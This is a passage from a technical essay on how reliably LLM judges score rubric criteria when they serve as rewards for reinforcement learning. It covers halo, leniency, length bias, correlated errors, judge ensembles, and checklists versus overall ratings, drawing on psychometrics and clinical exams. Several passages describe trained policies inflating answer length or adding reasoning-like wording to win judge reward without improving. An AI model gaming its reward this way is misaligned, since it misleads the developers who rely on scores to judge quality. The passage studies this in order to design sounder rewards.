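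Extra questions shrink only the second term. With $r = 0.3$, ten questions leave 0.30 + 0.07 = 37% of the original error variance. A hundred leave 30.7%, and no number of questions brings it below 30%. Ten questions that each have a reliability of 0.5 reach 0.73 together, compared with 0.91 if their errors were uncorrelated, and adding more questions cannot raise reliability above 0.77. For questions with the within-prompt reliability of 0.2 from the earlier example, the ceiling is 0.45.

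The formula fits real verdicts fairly well. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-element checklists. The judge's errors on different elements correlated at only 0.063, but with ten elements that should multiply the variance of the number of errors per answer by $1 + 9 \times 0.063$, or about 1.57. The observed variance was 0.72, against 0.47 for independent errors, a ratio of 1.53. Checking most of these elements was close to searching for a particular sentence. Errors could easily be more correlated on criteria that leave more to the judge's opinion.

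### Leniency, halo and a taste for length

Some judges mark higher than others. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this and other rater errors in a pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve judge models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam, which awards up to 1,000 points across five competencies. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each essay three times.

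On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. All twelve judges' scores had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation wouldn't notice the gap. On the English essays, the averages of two trained human markers differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. The judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair, so their wider range is not only due to comparing eleven judges with two people.

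A judge's leniency also depends on its instructions and on which model is used. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points on a task of marking answers right or wrong, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much.

A constant offset cancels in GRPO unless different judges score rollouts of the same prompt. In Sunkavalli's audit, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, so a developer who split one group between those two versions would reward rollouts for being scored by the older one. On yes/no criteria, a lenient judge can also produce more ties.

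*Halo* occurs when a rater's general impression of a piece of work affects the marks on every separate quality, so it does not cancel in this way. Response B in the bicarbonate example does the arithmetic neatly but recommends the dangerous full dose. Its correct reward was 0.32, against 0.49 for C, which recommends the safe dose. If the judge is impressed by the neat working and wrongly decides that B also explains partial correction and avoids the overcorrection pitfall, those two verdicts raise B's reward to 0.62, above C's.

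Sunkavalli estimated halo by fitting a model of essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, then correlating the residuals across each judge's five marks. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If $r$ in the formula were exactly 0.26, averaging the five marks would leave 41% of a single mark's error variance, compared with 20% if the errors were independent.

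It is unclear whether human markers show less halo than judges. The pre-registered comparison suggested that judges had somewhat more, but it used different essays and marking schemes for judges and humans. Sunkavalli then had the judges mark two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human markers, and this time the median judge showed less halo than the humans. Its halo estimate was 0.19 on one set, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli leaves the question open, partly because the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. When the model included no judges, the estimates for the same human markers were between 0.00 and 0.26.

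A judge's bias toward length or style can also raise several verdicts at once. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics, changing only the judge. Before training, 4% of responses reached 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o mini, 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% with gpt-oss-120b. The optimizer can lengthen answers by itself, but all four runs used the same one. Some of the extra text may have met more criteria, so the increase may not all be judge error. With GPT-4o mini, however, a length penalty cut the share to 0.2% without lowering the evaluation score.

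### Criteria that collapse into a few factors

A long rubric can behave like a short one if a single impression drives many of the judge's verdicts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four judges compared each model's response with a baseline response on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Although the judges were instructed not to mix the criteria, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93.

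Halo is only one possible reason. The models in that comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and across such a range almost any two good qualities will rise together. But the factor analysis showed a similar collapse for a set of newer models, so the range probably isn't the whole explanation. The rubric also linked correctness and conciseness by stating under both that short answers typically score higher.

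*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had earlier analyzed 12,000 GPT-4o judgments on the same five criteria. The largest factor combined correctness, completeness and style, whose loadings (correlations with the factor) were 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Safety and conciseness had loadings near zero. A policy trained on the sum of the five scores would therefore get much of its reward from whatever this factor represents, and the judge could score good style as correctness.

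The judges' overall verdicts also didn't closely follow their scores on the individual criteria. In Feuer and colleagues' data, a statistical model that allowed for curved effects and interactions between criteria left 26% of the variance in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. A judge asked to consider five criteria may therefore not combine them consistently in its overall rating.

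Shared scoring methods can affect whole benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge was a better predictor of similar results than whether they measured the same concept.

### One call per criterion, or one call for all

One remedy for halo is to ask for each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge doesn't see the others. Sunkavalli tried this on 125 essays with six inexpensive judges. The median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. By the formula, this would reduce the error variance of a five-criterion mean from 45% to 33% of a single criterion's, if the single marks are as accurate as before. The test did not measure whether they are.

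Other comparisons found less practical difference. When Feuer and colleagues had judges assess correctness, conciseness and style in isolation, the scores changed dramatically but the model rankings stayed largely the same. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three LLM judges both ways on 5,003 human-labeled response-criterion pairs. Their conclusions about accuracy and shared errors held in both modes. However, rankings of whole models are a weak test for training, because rollouts of one prompt are much closer in quality.

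Joint calls are cheaper because fewer are needed. The bicarbonate prompt takes 16 joint calls instead of 112 separate ones. To reduce cost, *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese conversations, uses one call for all criteria of a response, so the judge processes the conversation only once. The call still returns a separate yes or no for each criterion.

Separate calls can't remove every impression shared across the scores, since the judge sees the whole response and has the same preferences each time. A finer breakdown also doesn't automatically improve agreement with people. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), models agreed with human markers better on one overall score than on separate traits. Short keyword prompts generally worked better for the traits, while longer descriptions often helped with the overall score. Scoring a few hundred rollouts both ways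 before paying for separate calls would show whether the order within each prompt changes and whether the new order agrees better with human labels.

### Why internal consistency cannot isolate the judge

The usual measure of internal consistency is *Cronbach's alpha*, which compares the variances of the separate items with the variance of their total. For yes/no items it is the same as the older Kuder–Richardson formula, *KR-20*:

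$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{s_X^2}\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of responses that meet criterion $k$, and $s_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If the criteria tend to be met together, the total varies more than it would if they were independent, and the coefficient rises.

Halo also makes a judge more likely to mark criteria as met together. In the earlier example of ten questions, each with reliability 0.5 and errors that correlate at 0.3, any two answers correlate at 0.65. Alpha is 0.95, but the true reliability is only 0.73, because alpha counts the shared error as true variance. A judge with a stronger halo can therefore look more reliable.

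*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, gives the general reason. It replaces the single error term of classical test theory with one term for each source of variation, called a *facet*. For response $i$, criterion $k$ and judge $j$, a score becomes

$$X_{ikj} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_k + \nu_j + \nu_{ik} + \nu_{ij} + \nu_{kj} + \nu_{ikj}$$

The term $\nu_i$ is the quality of the response, $\nu_j$ is the judge's leniency, and $\nu_{ij}$ is this judge's particular liking for this response, including halo, plus random error. With several judges, one can estimate the variance of $\nu_{ij}$ from differences in how they rank the responses. With one judge under one prompt, $\nu_i$ and $\nu_{ij}$ are always combined in a single number, so one cannot tell from the scores whether a response is good or this judge just happens to like it.

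Zhu's experiment used 210 answers to 15 science questions, assembled from sentences so that the correct verdict on every checklist element was known. The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It got 4.72% of those verdicts wrong, nearly always by marking an absent element as present. KR-20 was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have produced almost the same KR-20, so the 0.52 is not a measure of the judge's accuracy.

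The close match was partly luck. Independent judge errors would have lowered KR-20 to an average of 0.470, but the judge's errors clustered within responses, which raised it again. With only 13 question groups among the usable answers, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to +0.07.

Zhu then simulated banks that differed in how widely the answers varied in quality, keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72%:

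| Spread of quality in the bank | Mean KR-20 |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |

Spread is the width of the range from which the simulation drew each answer's chance of containing an element. A judge with a 10% error rate produced a coefficient of 0.45 on a bank with spread 0.6, and one with a 20% error rate produced 0.46 on a bank with spread 0.8, so a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the coefficient alone.

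The right statistic depends on the question, and most questions about the judge need either correct verdicts or some variation in the judging. This table adapts Zhu's list and adds a row for comparing judges:

| Question | Statistic | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy | Correct verdicts |
| Which criteria does it get wrong, and in which direction? | False-accept and false-reject rates for each criterion | Correct verdicts |
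| Does the wording of its instructions matter? | Variance between phrasings | Several phrasings |
| Do judges favour different responses? | Response-by-judge variance | Several judges |
| Do the criteria rank responses consistently? | KR-20 or alpha | None |
| Would a pass survive a different sample of criteria? | Livingston–Lewis consistency and accuracy | None |

Livingston–Lewis accuracy differs from ordinary accuracy because it treats the checklist as a sample from a larger pool of criteria and counts sampling variation as error. With a pass mark of five elements, it was 0.78 for the error-free verdicts and 0.81 for the judge, although the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct for 93% of the answers.

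Error rates for each criterion are the most useful figures for repairing a rubric. In Zhu's bank, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a good start.

Without correct verdicts to compare against, a developer can still reword the instructions and measure how much the scores change, but three phrasings are too few. In Zhu's simulations of such a study, the estimated variance between phrasings had a standard deviation of 0.183, while the true variance was about 0.175. Repeating one phrasing is no substitute, and it can also mislead. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of repeated calls at first returned identical answers because the service had stored them, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

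Zhu also objects to fixed cut-offs. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend a reliability above 0.7 and interpret a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". They calculate reliability by dividing the variance in estimated quality by the sum of that variance and estimation error. Like a retest correlation, it therefore falls when the scored samples are similar in quality, even if the judge is just as precise.

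Zhu's objection is sound when applied to the judge's ability. But if the samples are real rollouts of one prompt, a low value is still a problem for training, and a wider bank would only hide it.

### More judges or more criteria

When $J$ judges each score $K$ criteria and a developer averages everything, the error variance for comparing responses is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{ik}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{ikj}^2}{KJ}$$

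Leniency drops out because it is the same for every response. The middle term is the shared error $r\sigma^2$ from the first formula, and only extra judges reduce it. The next table shows different ways to divide ten verdicts, again with $r = 0.3$. Its values hold if the criteria all measure the same quality and the rest of the error is independent for each verdict. In the last column, half of the shared error is assumed to be common to all the judges.

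| Ten verdicts | Remaining error, judges independent | Remaining error, judges half alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 10 criteria | 37% | 37% |
| 2 judges, 5 criteria each | 22% | 30% |
| 5 judges, 2 criteria each | 13% | 25% |

Sunkavalli's essay data allow a similar calculation for total marks, which already sum scores on five competencies. The variance between essays on the same topic was 13,716, the judge-by-essay variance was 3,471, and the variance between repeated calls was 1,877. One call to one judge gives a reliability of 0.72 for comparing essays. Unlimited calls to that judge give 0.80, and one call to each of two judges gives 0.84. These figures use the average of many such judges as the measure of true quality, so they count any preference shared by all the judges as quality.

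Anand found the same pattern in benchmarks, which compare models and use prompts as items. With a generic 0–5 rubric, one current judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, however many prompts it scored. Five judges could reach it with thirty prompts. In a panel that included some weaker judges, switching to MT-Bench's own template, which has a 1–10 scale and some reference answers, reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. This is a reason to improve the judge prompt before paying for a panel.

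The benefit of a second judge depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges often make the same ones. They compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities without written reasoning. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected from independent errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect noisy human labels or marking conventions that the judges never saw. Still, passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these LLM judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the best possible threshold.

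A plain average of two judges' scores can also do worse than the better judge alone. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging helps only when the worse judge's error variance is less than three times the better one's. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times.

Liu and colleagues tested judge ensembles in training, using whole-checklist ratings and scoring the policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Their method, RaRE, makes two changes to a plain average. It reads the probabilities a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5 and gives the judge's expected rating the weight

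$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}}$$

where Var is the variance of that distribution, so a judge torn between 2 and 4 counts for less. It also masks rollouts on which the judges differ by more than a set share of the scale. A masked rollout receives the average reward of the unmasked ones in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
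| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average with masking | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, plain average with masking | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weighting with masking | 0.364 |

The plain average scored between its two judges, and confidence weighting alone scored slightly below both of its judges. The combination beat the best single judge by 2.5 points. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the evaluator, but the combination also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the responses.

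The result looks fragile, though. Masking helped the Gemini pair, but with a plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini it gave a lower score than either judge alone. Only one of the four masking thresholds tried with the Gemini pair beat no masking. It masked 5% of rollouts and scored 0.330 on a subset of 1,000 prompts, compared with 0.314 for no masking and 0.273 for masking 2%. These uneven results may reflect variation between training runs, which the published intervals for HealthBench do not include. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 0.406 with the best single judge to 0.412, a gain that was not statistically significant over five runs.

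Masking can also discard the judgment that matters most. Suppose one judge gives response B a low score because 780 mEq is dangerous, and the other gives it a high score for its arithmetic. Because they disagree sharply, masking sets B's advantage to zero, and the policy receives no penalty for recommending the full dose. If both judges give B a high score for its arithmetic, they agree, and B keeps its undeserved reward. It is therefore worth checking on a labelled sample how often a second judge is right where the first is wrong before adding it.

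## What one question can cover and what it leaves out

A question can be too narrow even when judges agree perfectly on the answer. Suppose the only question about the four bicarbonate responses is whether each one applies the bicarbonate formula. Any competent judge can answer that, so reliability would be close to 1. But A and B would pass and C and D would fail, so B, which gives a dangerous full dose, would earn a higher reward than C, which gives a safe one. Psychologists call this problem *construct underrepresentation*, meaning that the measure covers only part of the quality it should measure.

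### How much a perfect item can miss

Take a construct that is the sum of $m$ parts. Each part has a variance of 1, and any two of them correlate at $r$. If one item measures one part without error, its correlation with the whole construct is

$$\frac{1+(m-1)r}{\sqrt{m\,[1+(m-1)r]}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)r}{m}}$$

If a construct has seven equally weighted, unrelated parts and an item measures one of them without error, the item's correlation with the construct is 0.38, so it accounts for 14% of the construct's variance. That share rises to 40% if the parts correlate at 0.3 and to 83% if they correlate at 0.8. Asking the question again or using a better judge won't raise the share, because the item already has no measurement error.

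Rollouts of one prompt may differ only in the dose or only in the working, so $r$ is likely to be lower among them than across answers from weak and strong models. One item can therefore cover much less of the construct within a GRPO group than you would expect from a test on a mixed response bank.

The choice of prompts also limits coverage. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who test health professionals, advises that an exam's tasks should represent the whole domain, because performance on one task doesn't predict performance on another. A rubric may completely cover a question about bicarbonate, but if the training set has no prompts about when to send a patient to hospital, the reward doesn't measure that skill.

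### The case for a single item

In 2002 the marketing researcher John Rossiter argued that some constructs have no separate parts for a single question to miss. He held that one question is enough if the object and the attribute are both *concrete*, meaning that raters know exactly what they are rating and the property has one clear meaning. Ang and Eisend (2018), in *Single versus Multiple Measurement of Attitudes*, give purchase intention as an example. People know which product the question is about and what it means to intend to buy it, so more items would only reword the question.

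Bergkvist and Rossiter tested the idea in 2007 with advertisements for painkillers, coffee, pension plans and jeans. They compared single-item and multi-item measures on *predictive validity*, which is how well a measure predicts something it ought to predict. Here, a person's attitude to an advertisement should predict their attitude to the brand. The correlation between the two attitudes didn't differ significantly between single-item and multi-item measures. They got the same result in a 2009 follow-up, except for wine.

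Diamantopoulos, Sarstedt and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines for choosing between multi-item and single-item scales for construct measurement*, objected that the significance test was meant for independent samples, while both correlations came from the same people. They repeated the study with a suitable test. Each of 520 students saw two of four advertisements, and the researchers compared every item of a five-item scale with the whole scale. These are the correlations with brand attitude for the full scale and three of its items:

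| Measure of attitude to the ad | Insurance | Painkillers | Jeans | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Like/dislike | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Good/bad | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Informative/uninformative | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Each item used alone did significantly worse than the full scale, except like/dislike for painkillers. But like/dislike lost at most 0.09, while informative/uninformative lost between 0.29 and 0.43. The choice of item mattered far more than using five items instead of one good one.

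The best item is hard to pick in advance. In a second study, 100 consumers saw an advertisement for a car. The item "enjoyable" predicted their liking for the brand as well as the full five-item enjoyment scale did (0.63 for both), and "thrilling" was the worst of the five items at 0.49. In a third study, 50 other people rated four car brands. "Thrilling" was then the only item that matched the scale for all four brands, and "enjoyable" fell to 0.42 for one brand, against 0.65 for the scale. The test for a match was also lenient, because a test on 50 people can miss real differences. In one case, 0.56 counted as a match for 0.63.

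Diamantopoulos and colleagues then simulated 181,758 datasets, varying the length of the scales, the correlations between items, the sample size and the quality of the chosen item. The full scale predicted the outcome significantly better in 60% of them and the single item in 14%, with no significant difference in the rest. In almost all of that 14%, the single item correlated more strongly with the outcome than the other items did. When all the items were equally good, the full scale predicted significantly better in 66% of datasets and the single item in essentially none.

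Their guidelines allow a single item if the sample is smaller than 50, if the expected relationships are weak (correlations below 0.30), or if the items are close to interchangeable. For the last condition, they suggest correlations between items above 0.80 or an alpha above 0.90, plus a check that the items repeat each other in meaning. Small samples and weak relationships mostly make the advantage of a longer scale harder to detect. They don't make the single question any better, so they give a developer little reason to use one when a judge will answer it for every rollout in a long training run. The condition that matters for reward design is the overlap between items.

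The best evidence for Rossiter's side comes from Ang and Eisend, who reanalyzed 189 advertising studies with nearly 40,000 participants. They tested whether measured effects, such as the effect of humour on attitudes, depended on how many items were used to measure attitudes. In 21 of 22 tests, they found no significant difference. However, these tests could miss large differences. The average effect of publicity versus advertising on brand attitude was −0.22 in single-item studies and +0.20 in multi-item studies, but that gap was not significant. The differences had no consistent direction, which is some evidence against a large general penalty for single items.

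Much of the dispute concerns which constructs count as concrete. Ang and Eisend describe a 2015 study in which single items measuring concern with weight and preference for natural food predicted milk consumption less well than longer scales did. Bergkvist dismissed the result, partly because one of the constructs may not have been concrete. If supporters can reclassify a construct after a bad result, the rule is hard to refute, so a developer should apply it before seeing any scores. "Is the response in French?" is clearly concrete. "How good is this answer?" has a concrete object, the answer, but "good" could mean correct, safe, clear or all of these.

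### Does one question work for a broad construct?

The model of correlated parts predicts that one item will work well only when the parts strongly correlate. That fits Loo's finding that single items were defensible only for homogeneous constructs. Verster, Sandalova and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Single-Item Ratings Versus Traditional Multiple-Item Questionnaires*, found a similar result in survey answers from 2,489 young Dutch adults. For instance, they compared the item "tense" with a six-item tension subscale and with the 32-item mood questionnaire that contains it. By their criterion, all but one of the single items agreed with their own subscales, but nine of 13 did not agree with the full questionnaire.

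That criterion is weak. It counts two measures as agreeing if at least 95% of the differences between them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average difference. Almost any bell-shaped set of differences meets that condition, however large the differences are. The correlations are more informative, and they were considerably higher with the subscales than with the full questionnaires.

However, Matthews, Pineault and Hong (2022) found no relation between how broad experts judged a construct to be and how reliable or valid a single item for it was. The source of the single item may explain the conflict. Loo and Verster and colleagues took an item from a longer scale, which could cover only part of a broad construct. A question about the whole construct, such as overall job satisfaction, doesn't have that limit.

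Verster and colleagues recommend one overall question for complex constructs. Their example is the hangover, for which researchers have identified 47 symptoms. A scale that adds up only some of them may leave out the one that bothers a person most, but that person can still take it into account in an overall rating. This is also a reason to prefer a direct rating to a rubric whose author forgot something important.

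People know how bad their own hangover is, but a judge model has to detect a problem in an answer and recognize that it matters. If the judge directly rates an answer about bicarbonate 7, the developer can't tell whether it took the dose into account. With a written criterion about the dose, the developer at least knows that the judge was asked to check it.

### Signs of a quality and parts of a quality

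The cost of leaving out a criterion depends on how it relates to the construct. Fuchs and Diamantopoulos (2009), in *Using single-item measures for construct measurement in management research*, set out the two standard models. *Reflective* items are effects of the construct. If $\eta$ is the construct and $x_i$ the score on item $i$, then

$$x_i = \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item responds to the construct and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. "I feel lonely" and "I feel alone" are reflective items, because a change in loneliness should change the answers to both. Each is a sample from a large pool of possible questions, and dropping one costs some precision but leaves the construct as it was.

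*Formative* items are the parts that make up the construct, so the equation runs the other way:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \cdots + \gamma_k x_k + \zeta$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is how much part $i$ contributes, and $\zeta$ is whatever belongs to the construct but isn't on the list. These items can't replace one another, so a formative measure needs to include all the parts, not just a sample. As $\zeta$ grows, it becomes less clear what the measure is about.

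The bicarbonate rubric is largely formative. Suppose its author forgets the criterion about recommending roughly 150 mEq. The remaining weights add up to 4.3, and the rewards become:

| Rubric | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven criteria | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Without the dose criterion | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

B now scores higher than C. The other six verdicts are correct, but the total now measures visible arithmetic more than safe treatment.

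Internal consistency gives no warning of this, because the parts of a construct needn't correlate with each other. Return to the construct with seven unrelated parts, and assume the judge makes no errors:

| Questions | Alpha | Correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rewordings of a question about one part | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| One question on each of six parts | 0 | 0.93 |
| One question on each of all seven parts | 0 | 1.00 |

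A developer who chose the one with the highest alpha from these rubrics would pick the worst. Deleting items that correlate poorly with the rest is common, but it is risky for the same reason. In a medical rubric, the deleted item may be the only one about a dangerous drug interaction.

Fuchs and Diamantopoulos describe a better check, which is to add one overall question that summarizes the construct but isn't one of its parts, and see whether the parts relate to it. For a rubric, the answer to that question could be a direct rating from a judge that hasn't seen the criteria or, better, from an expert.

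### Sorting real rubric criteria

Imagining an edit to a response can help show whether a feature is part of the quality being scored or only a sign of it. Adding "call emergency services now" to an answer about crushing chest pain makes the advice safer, so that instruction is part of safe advice. Adding "therefore" between two sentences may make an answer look better reasoned without improving the reasoning, so connecting words are only a sign of good reasoning, and a policy could learn to add them without reasoning any better.

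The next table applies this to typical criteria. Its last two rows come from an emergency care exam for Dutch doctors, which Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) studied in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*.

| Criterion | Construct | Type | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Replies in French" | Following instructions | Formative, concrete | An English answer can get full marks |
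| "Tells the user to call emergency services" | Safe advice | Formative, concrete | The reward ignores the most urgent step |
| "Is well reasoned" | Quality of reasoning | Reflective, abstract | Small, if similar questions remain |
| "Supplies oxygen" | Emergency treatment | Formative, concrete | The score ignores a critical action |
| "Communicates with patient effectively" | Communication | Reflective, abstract | Small, if similar questions remain |

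The type depends on the construct as well as the wording. If the construct is whether the model recognized an emergency, "tells the user to call for help" is a sign of it, and "describes the situation as life-threatening" could partly replace that item. Reasoning may itself be one part of a broader construct, such as a good answer. A single rubric can therefore contain several parts, some of which need more than one question. One question is enough for "replies in French", but "is well reasoned" may need a few differently worded questions to average out wording errors.

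With an abstract criterion, two constructs can also affect the same item. Fuchs and Diamantopoulos point out that the item's score then can't show which of them caused a change. A judge may mark "well reasoned" as met because the argument holds or because the prose is fluent, and the verdict is the same either way.

### Overall ratings and checklists in clinical exams

Medical schools have compared overall ratings with checklists for decades. In an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), students move through timed stations, each with a task such as examining a patient or taking a history. An examiner may tick off actions on a checklist, give a *global rating* of the performance, or do both.

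The usual objection to checklists is that they reward thoroughness. An expert who reaches the right diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions may score lower than a beginner who asks every question on the list. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) state their conclusion in their title, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. Response C showed that the bicarbonate rubric has the same weakness.

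However, the claim rested mainly on two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh later tested it on 27 stations with doctors in their first four years of internal medicine training. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings alone rose at only one. A checklist can evidently track expertise if it has the right items.

The largest comparison is *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015), which covers 45 studies with 1,819 trainees. Raters agreed with each other about as much on global ratings (0.78) as on checklists (0.81). The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76, so they shared 58% of their variance.

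The review provides limited evidence for a single overall question because its global scales averaged six items, compared with 19 for the checklists, although the results were similar without the studies that used a single-item rating. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same rater filled in both forms, which probably raised the correlation. Nearly all the tasks were technical, such as surgery and endoscopy, so they may provide little evidence about written advice.

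Ilgen and colleagues also found higher internal consistency for global scales (0.92) than for checklists (0.66). This doesn't necessarily count against checklists, because many of them covered several kinds of competence, as expected of a formative list, and a halo effect may have raised the figure for global scales.

Results vary much more from study to study than the averages suggest. Dankbaar and colleagues studied an exam with a checklist of critical decisions and a single 10-point question about how independently the doctor could work in an emergency department. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) is at the other extreme. In that study, 45 doctors made ultrasound images of the same healthy man's heart. An expert gave each set of images one rating from 1 to 5 and then scored the individual images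 on a long checklist.

| Study | Rater agreement, overall rating | Rater agreement, checklist | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dankbaar and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.30 for correct actions, 0.39 for timely ones | 0.19 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Dankbaar and colleagues recommend replacing checklists with more general ratings. Their examiners came from different specialties and disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. But the sample also put the checklist at a disadvantage. They measured rater agreement using videos of 22 doctors on two cases, where the whole class had averaged 92% and 96% on the checklist in the live exam. When nearly everyone completes almost every item, small disagreements between raters make up much of the remaining variance.

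The exam also had six more general questions about clinical skill, each on a seven-point scale. Rater agreement on the six combined was 0.49, no better than on the single 10-point question. Asking one rater for several impressions may add little to asking for one overall impression, as would happen if the overall impression largely determined the other ratings (a halo effect). Answers to the six questions can still show a doctor what to improve.

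In the ultrasound study, raters agreed more on the checklist total than on the overall rating, partly because images the doctor had failed to make scored zero. The total therefore depended heavily on the number of images, which two raters can easily agree on. When Nielsen and colleagues averaged the checklist scores instead of adding them, agreement fell to 0.66, close to the overall rating's 0.61. The average presumably left out the missing images, since dividing every total by the same number wouldn't have changed the agreement. The total and the overall rating tracked the doctors' experience about equally well, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.76, so the extra agreement brought no clear gain in validity.

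Raters agree more easily when they score concrete steps. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, a 22-item list of the steps in washing and dressing for surgery reached a reliability of 0.99. But overall ratings can also be very reliable. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, a study of simulated emergencies in children, checklists and overall ratings both exceeded 0.9. The study concluded that either can work with careful design and trained raters.

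Designers have also changed checklists by combining small steps into larger items and giving more marks to the important ones, as Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) describe in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*. When they rescored a final-year exam with simple marks, the pass-or-fail decision changed for only 3% of students, but they estimate that this was about 30% of those near the pass mark. Rubric details that hardly affect results across a wide range of candidates can matter a great deal for candidates of similar quality, such as rollouts of one prompt.

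Overall ratings and checklists can correlate highly and still identify different failures. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for 36 medical students in Rwanda who took a 15-station final exam. Students' overall exam scores from the two methods correlated at 0.92, but examiners' overall ratings recorded six failures at individual stations, while the checklists recorded none. Examiners may have seen a serious mistake that the checklist didn't cover, or they may have been too harsh. Only one examiner scored each student at each station, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

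Agreement between checklists and global ratings also varies by task. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared the two formats at 20 stations with 93 students in Saudi Arabia. Shared variance ranged from 35% at a physical examination station to 87% at a station on managing a patient's treatment. The average score at that physical examination station was 98%, so neither format had much variation to measure.

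Cases where the two formats disagree are useful for checking a reward. A developer can score a sample of rollouts with the rubric, have a different judge or an expert give each one an overall rating without it, and read the responses that scored high on the rubric but low overall. Some of those low ratings will be the second rater's mistakes, but the remaining responses are the best place to look for a missing criterion.

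## Policies trained on one overall rating and on several criteria

A rubric with several criteria can measure parts of a quality that a single question misses, but this is only useful if the trained policy improves. Several teams have tested this by training the same model on different rewards and comparing the results. Many of their tests also score answers against a list of criteria, which favours policies trained on such lists. A policy that learns to mention more things will score higher on a checklist test even when readers would have preferred a shorter answer.

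### Medical and science questions

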